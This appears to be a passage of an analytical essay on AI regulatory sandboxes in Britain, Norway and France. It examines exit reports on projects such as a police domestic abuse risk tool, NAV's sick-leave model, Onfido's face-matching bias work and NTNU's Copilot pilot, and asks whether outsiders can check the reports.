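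The police also planned to share scores with local councils and other public bodies, and perhaps with prosecutors and judges when someone applied for a protection order. They argued that sharing information directly could spare survivors from repeating painful accounts. The ICO told the police to consider how much of the prediction each recipient needed, to limit its use in a written agreement, and to explain how the tool had produced it.

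To inform the public, the ICO recommended describing the tool more clearly in the privacy notice and saw a likely benefit in publishing the results of fairness tests. It did not think the force had to give every audience the technical details. The ICO and the force thought that publishing information was unlikely to help suspects manipulate their scores, because the model uses existing crime records that suspects can't alter, but the force decided to test this assumption with a focus group.

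The ICO cited Avon and Somerset Police as an example because the force's published account of how it uses data includes a section on ethical considerations. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, a later investigation by Wilding and Burgess into predictive models in the same region, reported that for years few people in Bristol had known about a database that held records on close to half a million of them. A section on ethics can tell the public what a force intends, but people need test results to judge whether its models work.

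### The impact assessment

The force gave the ICO its impact assessment near the end of the project. The ICO found that the assessment mostly proposed relevant ways to reduce the risks they had discussed. But the force had scored those risks with a matrix about budgets, performance and reputation, which made little reference to the people whose data the force would use. On that matrix, a newspaper story about the tool could score higher than an injury to a victim the tool had rated as safe. Some participants in the ICO's first sandbox had made the same mistake.

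The ICO told the force to score physical, emotional and material harm to individuals, and to prioritise these risks over operational ones. It supplied its own list of possible harms as a guide. It also wanted each entry to show how the risk could breach a particular data protection principle and so affect people.

The original assessment had no scale for likelihood either, so the ICO couldn't tell how the force had reached its likelihood scores. The ICO's guidance requires organisations to consider severity and likelihood together. A significant possibility of very serious harm may count as a high risk, and so may a high probability of minor harm to many people.

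West Yorkshire Police added likelihood scores, which they planned to revise using the results of the trial, and replaced the defective matrix with a new one based on harm to individuals. The ICO did not review the new matrix because it treated that work as separate from the original sandbox plan, so readers do not know whether the new matrix is sound.

The ICO also asked the force to focus on the risks the tool adds to the existing process. For example, if the police changed how they record crime, new cases would no longer match the training data, which could make the model less accurate. The force documented a process for checking whether this had happened and committed to retraining the model if necessary.

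### The tool since the report

When the ICO published its report, the force was due to start a six-month trial in Leeds before the end of 2025, with closer supervision and monthly comparisons between the tool and DASH. As of early December 2026, the police do not appear to have published any results or confirmed that the trial began. A final accuracy figure would not be expected yet, because each prediction covers 12 months. If the trial started in December 2025 and ran for six months, the police could not check the last predictions until the middle of 2027. But the monthly comparisons should have produced some findings by now if the trial went ahead as planned.

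Under the original plan, the ICO would have received regular updates on the early testing. When the force replaced the shadow pilot with a trial deployment, the ICO advised on the preparations instead. The project ended before there were any trial results.

The police have also changed the method they meant to compare the tool with. In its replies to the IOPC, the force said it began using DARA in March 2026. DARA is a newer risk assessment from the College of Policing that should make coercive control easier to identify. The force had told the ICO about the planned change, but a trial that began in late 2025 would have had DASH as its baseline for the first few months and DARA afterwards. A tool that improves on DASH may not improve on DARA. Operation Rapid would complicate the comparison further, since a change in police response times could affect how often abuse recurs.

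Other official documents give little sign of the tool. HMICFRS's passage on artificial intelligence mentions a bot that checks the quality of case files and a system for analysing calls. The ICO audited the force with the force's consent, but its June 2026 notice, *West Yorkshire Police* (2026), doesn't mention the tool. The sections on domestic abuse courses and survivor panels in West Yorkshire Combined Authority's *Police and Crime Plan Priority Three* (2026) don't mention it either.

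A public register may eventually settle the question. In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the government announced that a new national body would publish a list of the AI tools that police use. Statewatch's *England and Wales* reports that forces may be able to leave out information to protect, for example, commercial interests or investigations. Completing the register also appears to be voluntary, although the government expects every chief constable to do so.

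## Reports that record doubt: cases from Norway and France

West Yorkshire Police left the sandbox with a trial to prepare, but some Norwegian participants left theirs without knowing whether they could lawfully build or use their systems. Datatilsynet published these doubts in non-binding advice, along with several questions that neither it nor the participants could answer.

### Permission to train and permission to use

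NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency, wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would stay off work. The law requires it to meet with the employee, the employer and the doctor by week 26 of an absence, unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. NAV has to decide in week 17 whether to hold the meeting, before it can know who will have recovered, and it suspected that it was holding too many. Its model would show an adviser the predicted length of the absence, with three factors pointing to a longer absence and three pointing to a shorter one. The adviser would then decide whether to call the meeting.

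Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022) records the regulator's doubt about whether NAV had a legal basis for training the model. When NAV joined the sandbox, the tool was almost ready and NAV had already examined the law thoroughly.

The GDPR lets a public authority use personal data without consent when it needs the data for its official tasks, but those tasks must have a basis in national law. The more intrusive the use, the clearer that law should be. NAV relied mainly on provisions that require it to hold the meetings and allow it to collect information for its work. These fit an adviser who reads one person's file to decide on one meeting. But to train the model, NAV used the records of many people who were no longer on sick leave, including their diagnoses, absence history and free text from their sick notes. Datatilsynet thought the provisions, on a natural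 reading, did not cover this.

The doubt about training also affected the use of the model, because Datatilsynet accepted that NAV could have a legal basis for using it to support advisers only if NAV had developed it lawfully. That condition is easy to miss in the English summary, Datatilsynet's *NAV*, which states that NAV "has a legal basis for using AI as support" and lists the uncertainty about development as a separate point. Datatilsynet did not say what NAV should do with the model it had already built. It advised that NAV would need a clear law before developing the model further, and that the public consultation on such a law would help give the work democratic backing.

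The regulator was comfortable with the research for PrevBOT but had doubts about its use. PrevBOT is a planned tool for detecting grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust online to abuse them. *Conceptualizing an AI-based Police Robot for Preventing Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (2021) introduced the idea, which relies on authorship analysis, or inferring facts about a writer from the text, to find online spaces that are unsafe for children. The Norwegian Police University College wanted to train the tool on chat logs from criminal cases in which a court had found grooming. It hoped the police could then intervene in conversations as they happened.

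Datatilsynet's project summary, *The Norwegian Police University College*, reports that the sandbox worked out how the college could lawfully do the research, and that starting it would be ethical. But a working PrevBOT would read the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. Datatilsynet warned that permission for the research "may be of little value" if the police could not lawfully use the result. It advised the college to plan early how to assess whether real use would be legal, perhaps in another sandbox project.

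The regulator also expected pressure to change the tool's purpose. The college wanted to prevent abuse, but software that recognises groomers could also collect evidence against them. Datatilsynet recommended that the college identify early which uses it considered unethical and try to rule them out during development. This was sensible advice for a project that was still a concept, because it is easier for a developer to leave out a function than for police to resist using it once it exists.

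The college planned to build PrevBOT on a Tsetlin machine, a fairly new method of machine learning whose conclusions should be easier to explain than those of a neural network. Researchers had shown that each of the planned features was possible in neural networks, but nobody knew whether the features would work in a Tsetlin machine, separately or together. The sandbox team never saw one running and made only a theoretical assessment, which left them "generally hopeful" that the method would contribute to more explainable tools in a few years.

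Both projects ran into laws that legislators had not written with machine learning in mind. Norway has since begun to address this for the police. Regjeringen's *Høring* (2024), a government consultation paper, proposed rules for using police data to test and develop information systems, and the government later put forward a bill that covers the subject.

### What counts as a fair model

West Yorkshire Police never decided how many false alarms they would accept to find one more serious case. NAV, by contrast, had a statute that suggested which error was worse. The law requires a meeting unless it is obviously unnecessary, so NAV treated a needless meeting as less serious than a missed one.

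NAV then compared the model's outcomes across groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age and diagnosis. It did not measure them against a fixed standard, so a model that served every group equally badly could pass. Datatilsynet added that a model can also be unfair to individuals, for instance when a rare combination of factors gives one person a very bad result.

An accurate model could still give the wrong advice, because the length of an absence is only a proxy for whether a meeting is needed. Datatilsynet gave the example of pregnant employees, some of whom may be on long-term sick leave when a meeting is obviously pointless. The same may be true of people who receive a partial disability pension and are on sick leave from their remaining hours while they wait for a full one. A correct prediction of a long absence would then point the adviser towards an unnecessary meeting.

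NAV also had to choose which groups to compare, since it could divide its users in many ways. Datatilsynet invited Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud to discuss this. The report suggests adding people with addictions, people with caring responsibilities and people on low incomes, and it warns that a model may especially disadvantage people who belong to two groups at once.

NAV still did not know how much inequality was too much. A model's unequal outcomes can be counted, unlike the unfair treatment some people already receive from advisers. Datatilsynet thought it hardly possible to set an acceptable percentage under Norwegian discrimination law. It also suggested that being invited to a meeting might be too minor a consequence to count as discrimination, and that a model with larger consequences would probably be judged differently.

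Akershus University Hospital, near Oslo, had a model of that kind. It was developing a tool to help doctors detect heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In *Reports from the sandbox projects*, Datatilsynet asks whether it is a "symptom of injustice" if the tool is better at diagnosing one type of patient than another. The hospital and Datatilsynet worked on this question with the ombud. A two-page 2023 paper by Ranjbar, Skolt and colleagues in *Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* summarises the result.

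Machine learning researchers have several numerical definitions of fairness. One requires a model to treat similar people similarly, so someone has to define "similar". Another, *statistical parity*, requires the model to flag the same proportion of each group. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 older patients have heart failure, but only 20 of 1,000 younger ones. A perfect model would flag exactly those patients and so fail statistical parity. To pass, it would have to miss sick older patients or flag healthy younger ones. For a diagnostic tool, it seems more useful to compare the share of sick patients that the model misses in each group.

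The law did not settle which measure of fairness to use. Ranjbar and colleagues found that the GDPR requires fairness without defining it, and that the term's meaning changes with what society considers fair. Norway's discrimination law was more helpful because it lists twelve protected grounds, including gender, ethnicity and age. A developer can learn from the list which groups to compare, but not which error to measure or how large a difference is acceptable. The paper leaves the choice of measure to further research.

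The report's most important argument is that a fairness assessment may cover the whole course of treatment. If the model misses heart failure more often in women, but women still get the same treatment as men, using the model might still be fair. This makes sense, since a wrong prediction harms patients only if it affects their treatment. But it also makes fairness harder to prove, because the hospital would need evidence about who received which treatment and when. Doctors who came to trust the tool might also stop ordering the examinations that used to catch its mistakes.

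Ranjbar and colleagues identify four sources of bias: existing inequalities in health care, data collection, the system's design and deployment, and its unjust use or misuse. They judge the risk in the ECG model to be low but recommend controls on the data, monitoring with the option of retraining, and training for clinicians. They give no error rates for any group, so the paper doesn't show why the risk was low.

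In its guidance *Innebygd diskrimineringsvern*, the ombud (LDO) asks developers to build in protection against discrimination at every stage from planning to use. Researchers at Akershus have continued working on this type of model. In May 2026, the hospital presented *Identifying undertreated heart failure patients in a respiratory ward using AI-ECG* (2026) at a heart failure congress. Also that month, in *Associations Between Echocardiographic Traits and AI–ECG Predictions of Heart Failure*, Stenhede, Orstad and colleagues (2026) investigated which features of the heart such predictions reflect, because this was still unclear. Without that knowledge, it is difficult to explain why a model works less well for one group than another.

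### Testing for bias without the necessary data

A hospital that doesn't record its patients' ethnicity can't compare the model's errors by ethnicity. Ranjbar and colleagues point out that information on the protected grounds is generally missing, and that collecting it may conflict with other rules.

Datatilsynet examined this conflict in more detail in the NAV report. NAV had a duty to check whether its model discriminated, and the check required data about the groups that people belonged to. The model already used some of this data, such as age, which was part of the basis for following up sick leave anyway. Data added only for the check would need its own legal assessment. People on sick leave could also reasonably expect NAV not to bring in information unrelated to their meeting.

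The distinction protects privacy, but it makes some kinds of discrimination harder to find. Suppose NAV leaves ethnicity out of the model, but another variable, such as occupation, acts as a proxy for it. NAV then needs data on ethnicity to test for discrimination, but that is the data it has the weakest claim to collect. Datatilsynet mentioned anonymised or artificial data as a possible solution but acknowledged that the sandbox had not discussed it in depth. It concluded that there may be no fully satisfactory answer.

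The French regulator, the CNIL, gave a shorter answer to the same problem. According to its *Bac à sable « IA et services publics »* (2025), the GDPR does not lift its general ban on using sensitive data because an organisation wants to audit an AI system. Developers must therefore test with data that is not sensitive but could still lead to discrimination. The CNIL noted that Article 10 of the AI Act might permit the use of sensitive data in defined cases. Its answer is easier to apply than Datatilsynet's, but the CNIL did not address how much discrimination tests without sensitive data would miss.

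### A university tries Copilot

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) wanted to know whether it was ready for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot adds a language model to programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and can search everything the user can access. NTNU tried using it to start a policy study, take meeting minutes and handle cases by email.

Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues (2024) reported the university's findings in *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365*. They wrote as much of it as they could with Copilot and had people check the text. They found the assistant excellent for people who already knew how to do the task, because those users noticed its mistakes. Someone doing a job for the first time could spend longer checking Copilot's work than doing the job themselves. Copilot also made errors when it seemed to have good enough information. They saw this as a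 serious risk in official decisions, where a public body must be able to explain how it reached its conclusion.

The team was also concerned about personal data. Copilot could combine documents in new ways and did not distinguish a finished, checked document from a draft. It could also be used to monitor employees' behavior and performance. The university has more than 70,000 users, so the team assumed that if something was possible, somebody would do it, and dismissed any safeguard that relied on telling everyone to be careful. Their evidence came from a small group of testers over a limited period, and they presented it as a snapshot of a product that was still changing.

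Datatilsynet's *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024) broadly supports these findings but rejects NTNU's impact assessment. The university had found it hard to state clear purposes for Copilot, so it assessed the tool as a whole and chose legitimate interests as the legal basis for "M365 Copilot in operation". Datatilsynet objected that Copilot is a tool, not a use of data. A university can use it for many purposes, and each needs its own legal basis and risk assessment. NTNU's document therefore did not meet the GDPR's requirements for an impact assessment.

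In the meeting minutes example, a secretary working without Copilot writes down the participants' names and roles and a summary of what they said. With Copilot, the university records and transcribes the meeting, so it also handles people's voices and manner of speaking, and any personal details Copilot finds in related emails and documents. The purpose is the same, but the university has to ask again whether it needs all this data to achieve it. The change is greater for the policy study, because a task that may have involved no personal data now involves some.

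NTNU attached its draft impact assessment, which runs to more than 70 pages, to its own report, so readers can compare the reasoning that the regulator rejected with the regulator's objections. This is rare, and it makes the NTNU case more informative than cases where only the regulator describes the participant's argument.

Datatilsynet was less certain about Copilot's log of its exchanges with users, which NTNU's administrators could open. It thought the log probably fell under a Norwegian ban on monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment. But the log's main purpose seemed to be maintaining the quality of the service, and an exception for running a computer network might cover that.

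Datatilsynet concluded that Norwegian organisations could use Copilot, "but not for everyone and not for everything". It advised them to put their access rights in order first, because Copilot exposes old weaknesses. A personnel file left open to all staff for years may do little harm until an assistant finds it and quotes from it. The regulator recommended that organisations then introduce the tool in small steps, for selected roles and suitable tasks, and keep checking the quality of its output. It considered personnel management especially risky. It also suggested looking at narrower products, such as a transcription tool or a chatbot limited to approved sources.

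NTNU decided it was not ready for a full introduction of Copilot, partly because its own information was not well enough organised, and chose to start with selected roles. It could not fix some of the problems itself. For example, customers could not switch off Copilot's access to users' mailboxes, and only Microsoft could change that. Microsoft had supported the project but was not the participant, and Datatilsynet could do little more than say it expected suppliers to take such problems seriously.

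The project also left out the legality of the underlying cloud service, including transfers of data abroad and Microsoft's responsibilities under the GDPR. The EU's data protection supervisor had recently ruled on Microsoft's role in a service for EU institutions, and Microsoft and the European Commission had appealed. The advice on Copilot therefore assumed that an organisation had already established that the cloud service was lawful, although that question was before the courts.

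Datatilsynet may also revise its advice. The PDF preserves the report as published in November 2024, but the text on the regulator's website counts as current where it differs from the PDF.

### The CNIL's advice to three public services

The CNIL advised France Travail, Nantes Métropole and the Paris transport operator RATP. For each project, it gives the question, the relevant rule and its answer, but includes little of the discussion behind them.

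France Travail, the French public employment service, was building a tool to help its advisers suggest training to jobseekers. A language model would search a catalogue of more than 20,000 courses, using the jobseeker's profile and the adviser's instructions. The main question was whether this counted as an automated decision, which the GDPR generally prohibits when it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

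The CNIL accepted that the tool's suggestions could count as a decision, because the EU's Court of Justice had defined the term broadly in a 2023 ruling. If advisers always passed on the tool's first suggestion, the decision could legally count as fully automated even with a person involved. The CNIL therefore wanted advisers to have training, enough time and the freedom to disagree with the tool. It also found no sufficiently significant effect on jobseekers, since everyone would still be offered training, the tool did not control access to jobs, and advisers could propose any other course.

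Part of that last step is weak. The CNIL argued that the effect of a suggested course on someone's return to work is hard to measure, but an effect can be hard to measure and still be large. A jobseeker who spends months on an unsuitable course may lose a lot.

Datatilsynet had looked more closely at the consequences when NAV asked about fully automating its invitations in the future. A person whom NAV summons must attend and could, in the extreme case, lose sick pay for staying away, which could be significant enough for the prohibition on fully automated decisions to apply. A person whom NAV doesn't summon can still ask for a meeting, so the effect is smaller if they can use that right in practice. Datatilsynet noted that not everyone on sick leave has the resources to do so. NAV's fairness assessment treated a missed meeting as the worse error, but under the rules on automated decisions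 the invitation is the more serious outcome. Datatilsynet left it to NAV to judge whether it could separate the two outcomes in practice.

The CNIL listed possible sources of bias in the French tool, such as location and gender inferred from names, and reported that the teams had found no particular risk of discrimination in the intended use. It didn't describe any tests or list the data the teams reviewed, so readers can't check the conclusion.

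Nantes Métropole, the authority for the Nantes area, wanted to compare each household's water use with that of similar households and print advice on the bill. The CNIL considered the public-interest task of supplying water the best legal basis. Subscribers' contracts did not mention training an algorithm, so the CNIL told Nantes to check that training was compatible with the purpose for which the data had been collected. Datatilsynet had demanded a clearer law in NAV's case, though NAV was using health records, which the GDPR protects more strictly than water bills.

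The more immediate obstacle was tax secrecy, which prevented Nantes from obtaining some of the data it needed from other authorities. The CNIL and the city identified a promising legal route but did not confirm it. Meanwhile, Nantes worked with invented data. It tested two anonymisation methods and found that both preserved the expected statistical patterns. The CNIL warned that real data could behave differently, because a family with unusually many children, for example, might be identifiable even after anonymisation.

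RATP was studying sensors that measure distance by timing how long a signal takes to bounce back. They show people as shapes, usually without recognisable faces. The CNIL decided that whether the images are anonymous depends on where and why an operator uses the sensors. If ordinary security cameras cover the same area, the operator could match the shapes to faces, so the data is personal even if nobody ever does. The data is also personal if the purpose is to send staff to a particular individual, such as an intruder, because that singles the person out.

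This is the clearest reasoning in the French document, and another operator could apply it to a different station. The CNIL also explained that counting passengers qualifies as a statistical use, which is subject to more flexible rules, only if the count does not itself trigger an immediate decision such as closing a crowded platform. RATP had proposed both long-term planning and managing passenger flows in real time. The CNIL concluded that some of these uses qualified as statistical but did not specify which.

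## Whether an outsider can check an exit report

Readers had to take the CNIL's finding about discrimination in France Travail's tool on trust. Other exit reports also ask for trust on some points while giving readers enough to check others. Five tests help to separate the two. A document is *publicly auditable* if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Does the publisher state its claim precisely enough that the claim could turn out to be wrong?
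- Does it give the argument that leads from the facts to the claim?
- Does it show the evidence, including results that count against the claim?
- Can someone independent repeat the check, or probe the claim with a different one?
- Can outsiders challenge the record, and does the publisher update it when they are right?

These tests draw on an older debate about openness in science. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, proposed a standard called "intelligent openness" in *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), its report on research data. Outsiders should be able to find the data, understand them, judge their reliability, and use them. The academy argued that openness exposes error and fraud only if people can understand and assess what they are given. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), by a member of the group behind the report, adds that releasing information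 in bulk usually doesn't achieve this. Preparing data properly for scrutiny and reuse costs between 1 and 10 per cent of research funding.

The academy also accepted that commercial value, privacy, safety and security are legitimate reasons to withhold data. An exit report could therefore leave out patient records or trade secrets and still pass the five tests, as long as readers could assess its conclusions.

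Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* warns against expecting too much from disclosure and lists ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. For example, an organisation can hide an important document among hundreds of trivial ones, and people who discover a problem may have no power to fix it. Disclosure also puts the burden of finding and interpreting information on individuals. *Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold algorithms in companies and public bodies to account without a critical audience. The tests therefore cover what outsiders can do with a document as well as what it contains.

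### What Onfido published and the ICO left out

Onfido's sandbox project was about reducing bias in its software that compares a person's selfie with the photo on their identity document, for instance when they open a bank account online. The software can make two kinds of mistake. In a false acceptance, it matches two different people, which could let a fraudster use someone else's identity. In a false rejection, it turns away the document's real owner.

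In the summary of its September 2020 exit report on Onfido, the ICO writes that the results "appear successful". Later in the report, it attributes this judgment to Onfido, and in its closing statement it describes the company as "reportedly mitigating" the bias significantly. One agreed objective was to measure how far the research had succeeded, but the ICO doesn't give an error rate for any group.

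The exit report does link to a research paper by Onfido's own staff. Bruveris, Gietema and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition*, give the following information, none of which is in the exit report:

- The training data consisted of 6.8 million pairs of images. About 61 per cent of the pairs involved European documents, 4.7 per cent Asian ones and only 0.5 per cent African ones.
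- The team started with a general face recognition model and trained it further on selfies and documents. This reduced false rejections from more than 20 per cent to 0.6 per cent but made the differences in false acceptances between continents larger.
- The false acceptance rate for African documents was then 63 times the European rate. By showing the model under-represented groups more often during training, the team reduced the ratio to 2.5.
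- Results for individual countries were mixed. In a version balanced by continent, the false acceptance rate within China was about six times the rate for Asia as a whole.
- Before the correction, women had about twice as many false acceptances as men. A version balanced by country reduced the rate for both sexes but widened the gap between them.
- The same version had slightly more false rejections overall.
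- One training method failed. When the team trained the model on one continent at a time, it improved on African faces at the expense of Asian ones, and then the reverse.
- The team could not say how much of the difference was due to ethnicity and how much to other factors, such as cameras or the security features printed on documents.

These details change what "successful" means. The ICO says the work was meant to ensure that people from all backgrounds can use the services of Onfido's clients. But the large improvement was in false acceptances, which mainly matter for preventing fraud. False rejections, which shut people out, became slightly more common, though someone who read only the exit report would probably assume they had become less common.

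Onfido's data protection obligations prevented it from releasing the paper's images, so an outsider can try the method on other faces but cannot repeat the original test. More than a third of the training pairs had no label for sex, and the team chose not to infer it, partly to limit its use of sensitive data. Neither the paper nor the exit report gives error rates for the product that Onfido's clients were using when the project ended. Onfido said only that it would use a mixture of the paper's methods when it retrained its models.

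The exit report is better on the law. Onfido had labelled people by the country that issued their document, and the ICO considered these labels sensitive data because they would probably reveal racial or ethnic origin. The ICO pointed to a condition in British law that allows organisations to use such data to monitor equality of opportunity, as long as they don't use it to make decisions about particular individuals. This reasoning may not help a company in France, because the CNIL gave a stricter answer to the same question.

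The ICO also explained when Onfido was legally responsible for the data in its own right. Onfido acts on a bank's instructions when it checks the bank's customer, but when it combines images from many clients to improve its own models, it decides how to use them and takes on the main legal duties. A lawyer can follow this argument and disagree with it. An outsider can find the claim, the legal argument and much of the evidence in the two documents, but only because the company chose to publish a paper.

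### Why "more accurate" is not enough

Bruveris and colleagues treated false acceptances and false rejections separately. A regulator that reported only overall accuracy could mislead readers about which system was better.

Suppose that two tools each assess the same 100,000 domestic abuse incidents, of which 2,000 lead to serious violence.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases found | 1,600 | 1,000 |
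| Serious cases missed | 400 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 9,800 | 1,960 |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 97.0% |

Tool A makes 10,200 mistakes in 100,000 incidents (400 missed cases and 9,800 false alarms). Tool B is more accurate, with 2,960 mistakes, but it misses 600 serious cases that tool A would have found.

Whether tool A protects more people depends on how many incidents the police can follow up. Tool A flags 11,400. If the police can follow up all of them, they will reach 1,600 people in serious danger. But if they have time for only 3,000 and pick them at random from tool A's list, they will reach about 420. With tool B, they could follow up all 2,960 flagged incidents and reach 1,000. The better choice also depends on whether finding one more serious case is worth about 13 more false alarms.

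Readers could make this judgment if the regulator published just the counts in the table and the number of cases the police could follow up. At this scale, none of these figures would identify a victim or reveal how the tool works. The ICO published no such counts for the West Yorkshire tool.

### What the regulator has to take on trust

The ICO didn't publish Onfido's impact assessment either. The exit report mentions two of the risks Onfido considered: keeping images for research gives thieves more to steal, and someone whose images helped train the software might later have to pass its checks. Without the full assessment, readers can't see which other risks the company identified, how serious it thought they were, or which ones it dismissed.

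The regulator itself may not have seen much of the technical evidence. The ICO limited its conclusions about Onfido to the information it had reviewed, and it warns participants in clause 1.6 of its terms that its feedback is not an audit.

*Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), which Norway's regulator, Datatilsynet, commissioned from the consultancy Agenda Kaupang, found that the regulator's technical expertise was also a limitation. The consultancy carried out 25 interviews with participants, outside experts, ministries and Datatilsynet's own staff. Most interviewees were positive, and participants especially valued the legal advice. But the evaluators found that Datatilsynet had less technical knowledge than some participants and could not give adequate technical advice to those who lacked such knowledge. In the projects with strong technical skills, the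 participants had brought those skills with them.

A regulator in this position can question a developer's reasoning about the law, but it has to rely heavily on the developer's account of how well the model works. The evaluators recommended that Datatilsynet hire more technical staff or bring in outside experts.

A regulator that relies on what it is told can miss problems, as a case outside the sandbox shows. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) concerned an algorithm that police forces across Britain use to search for faces in the Police National Database. The ICO had learned only the week before that the algorithm had a history of bias. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO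 asked the Home Office for urgent clarification.

The statement doesn't establish who knew about the bias or for how long, so it doesn't prove that anyone deliberately hid it. Sandbox participants also have stronger reasons to be open, since the ICO can expel them for knowingly withholding information. But the case shows that a regulator can remain unaware of an important fault despite regular dialogue.

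The ICO was also blunter here than it tends to be in exit reports. It complained publicly about the police within days, but ended the Onfido report by thanking the company for its "transparency and candour". Onfido may well have deserved the praise, but a regulator probably finds it easier to criticise an organisation it supervises from a distance than one it has worked with for a year.

### A report on a charity that had closed

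After the Cancer Awareness Trust went into liquidation, it no longer had a product to launch or a reputation with future users to protect. The ICO therefore had less reason to be tactful, but it still kept to general lessons instead of describing in detail what had gone well and badly.

On legal questions, the ICO's reasoning is still detailed. The Trust had planned a basic version of its website where people could ask about cancer without creating an account. The ICO pointed out that even without an account, people could be identified from technical data such as IP addresses and from what they typed about their illness. Consent would also be difficult because users might be asking on behalf of a child or another relative. The ICO therefore thought that legitimate interests might be a better legal basis, provided the Trust limited its use of data and assessed the effect on vulnerable people,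 including those near the end of life.

The ICO also warned against using one justification for every kind of sensitive data. For example, if the Trust had asked about religion to tailor its support, the conditions that might cover health data would probably not have applied. This advice is specific enough for another developer to use or another lawyer to challenge.

The exit report gives much less evidence about whether the website would have been safe. The ICO considered inaccurate answers a particularly significant risk because mistakes about health can have serious consequences. The Trust's main protection was to have the AI model base its answers on a library of material checked by cancer specialists. But a model can misstate what a reliable source says or leave out an important warning, and the ICO doesn't report how often that happened, or whether anyone measured it. It mentions that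 the Trust tested designs with users but gives no results.

The Trust submitted two drafts of its impact assessment. The ICO found the second clearer about how data would move through the system and how the Trust would protect it. Three areas still needed work: the rules for sharing data with other organisations, the plan for anonymising it, and the process for keeping the medical library up to date. The list is frank, but readers can't judge how serious the gaps were without seeing the drafts. The organisation best placed to publish them or answer questions was in liquidation.

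The ICO may have had good reasons for its restraint. Its duty of confidentiality still applied after the charity ran out of money, and an organisation in liquidation is poorly placed to correct mistakes in a draft. But this restraint meant that the public learned least about delivery in a case where the participant had failed, even though failures can teach other developers a lot.

### Refusals, disagreements and later events

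Exit reports cover only the projects that a regulator accepts. Agenda Kaupang, which evaluated the Norwegian sandbox, counted 63 applications and 13 admissions over the first four rounds. The evaluators thought that some applicants had misunderstood the sandbox's purpose, so there may have been little to learn from many of the other 50 projects.

Some refusals would have been informative, though. Paul and Åm report that Datatilsynet had excluded projects that were clearly illegal, or very harmful with little public value, but the officials they interviewed could not share details. Developers could use those cases to learn what the regulator won't accept. Without the worst proposals, the published reports make AI projects in general look more acceptable than they otherwise would.

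Projects that end without a published report, as the British one on predicting falls appears to have done, leave a similar gap.

Regulators rarely return to a project to see what happened. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project", one Norwegian official told Paul and Åm. Another thought the regulator was unlikely to come back with enforcement action, given its resources. In 2023, Datatilsynet had 68 staff for more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. Officials had advised that NAV needed a clearer law, and they were surprised that nothing seemed to have come of it. The NAV report includes what the regulator recommended in 2022, but a reader would have to look elsewhere to find out whether anyone acted on it. The Copilot report is a partial exception, because Datatilsynet may revise the version on its website.

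It is harder to find out what a regulator thought but decided not to publish. Paul and Åm say sandbox staff need participants to trust them enough to admit that work they have already done may break the law. They suggest this reliance on trust could also encourage the regulator to "tone down" controversial issues or legal concerns in public.

This worry is plausible, but the study offers limited evidence for it. Paul and Åm interviewed no participants and don't report comparing drafts with the published versions, so they could not show that anyone had softened a particular criticism. Datatilsynet also published serious doubts about NAV's model and PrevBOT, which is hard to explain if it routinely avoided embarrassing its partners. Paul and Åm praise the openness of the PrevBOT discussion.

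They have better evidence that the regulator's role had changed. When Datatilsynet found the legal basis for a project inadequate, it tended to look for a way forward rather than simply telling the participant to stop. In a project on software that analyses how pupils learn, it advised the developers to use a pending change to the Education Act to create the legal basis they lacked. An official who worked on the NAV project similarly said that the regulator would press the ministry to change laws that stood in the way of innovation. A regulator can properly tell legislators that a law is out of date, but one that wants the law to change so that a project can continue is no longer a neutral judge of that project, and readers should take this into account.

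Readers of an exit report also usually can't tell whether the regulator's experts disagreed, because they see only the position that emerged from internal approval. Staff told Agenda Kaupang that some of Datatilsynet's lawyers found sandbox work difficult because they did not want to give advice they weren't completely sure of. Each report went through internal approval before publication, and participants and staff agreed that this took too long.

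### Who reads the reports

Agenda Kaupang also had technical and legal experts read Datatilsynet's exit reports, which makes its evaluation one of the few independent assessments of such documents. The technical experts found that some reports gave solid insights a developer could apply, while others were mostly descriptive and superficial. The legal experts found that the reports seldom cited earlier decisions or guidance from other authorities. This makes it hard for a reader to tell whether advice follows settled practice or is the regulator's own new interpretation.

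The experts had only the published reports, not the AI systems, so they could judge how useful the explanations were but could not tell whether a model treated people fairly.

Few people outside the field seem to have read the reports closely. Datatilsynet promoted its work through seminars, podcasts and a newsletter, which had 591 subscribers in March 2023. Several outside experts told the evaluators that the material mainly reached "the congregation", meaning people who already followed the regulator. Datatilsynet had trouble reaching groups such as university researchers and large technology companies, who would be among the best qualified to challenge the technical claims. Publication had made scrutiny possible, but the sandbox still lacked much of the critical audience that *Transparent to whom* treats as essential.

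### Risks outside privacy law

A privacy regulator can advise only on the laws it enforces. Paul and Åm found that the Norwegian projects focused on questions such as data minimisation, consent and unlawful monitoring. Discrimination came up in a few, including the NAV and Akershus projects, but was less prominent. The projects did not address wider issues such as the carbon footprint of AI or structural discrimination.

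This also limits what readers can conclude from a favourable report, because a system can meet every requirement of privacy law and still do its job badly. The ICO concluded only that Onfido had probably complied with data protection law in its research project on bias. It did not consider how many fraudsters the software might let through, or how much a bank should rely on it. Both questions matter a great deal to the people whose identities Onfido checks.

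### The regulators' reply: reports are for teaching

The regulators could reasonably object that the five tests hold exit reports to a standard they were never meant to meet. Datatilsynet's officials told Paul and Åm that a sandbox project is "not a compliance check", and one described its purpose as "helping many by helping one". Staff also told Agenda Kaupang that the exit reports were mainly for recording conclusions that others could use. The ICO likewise publishes its reports to share lessons with other innovators.

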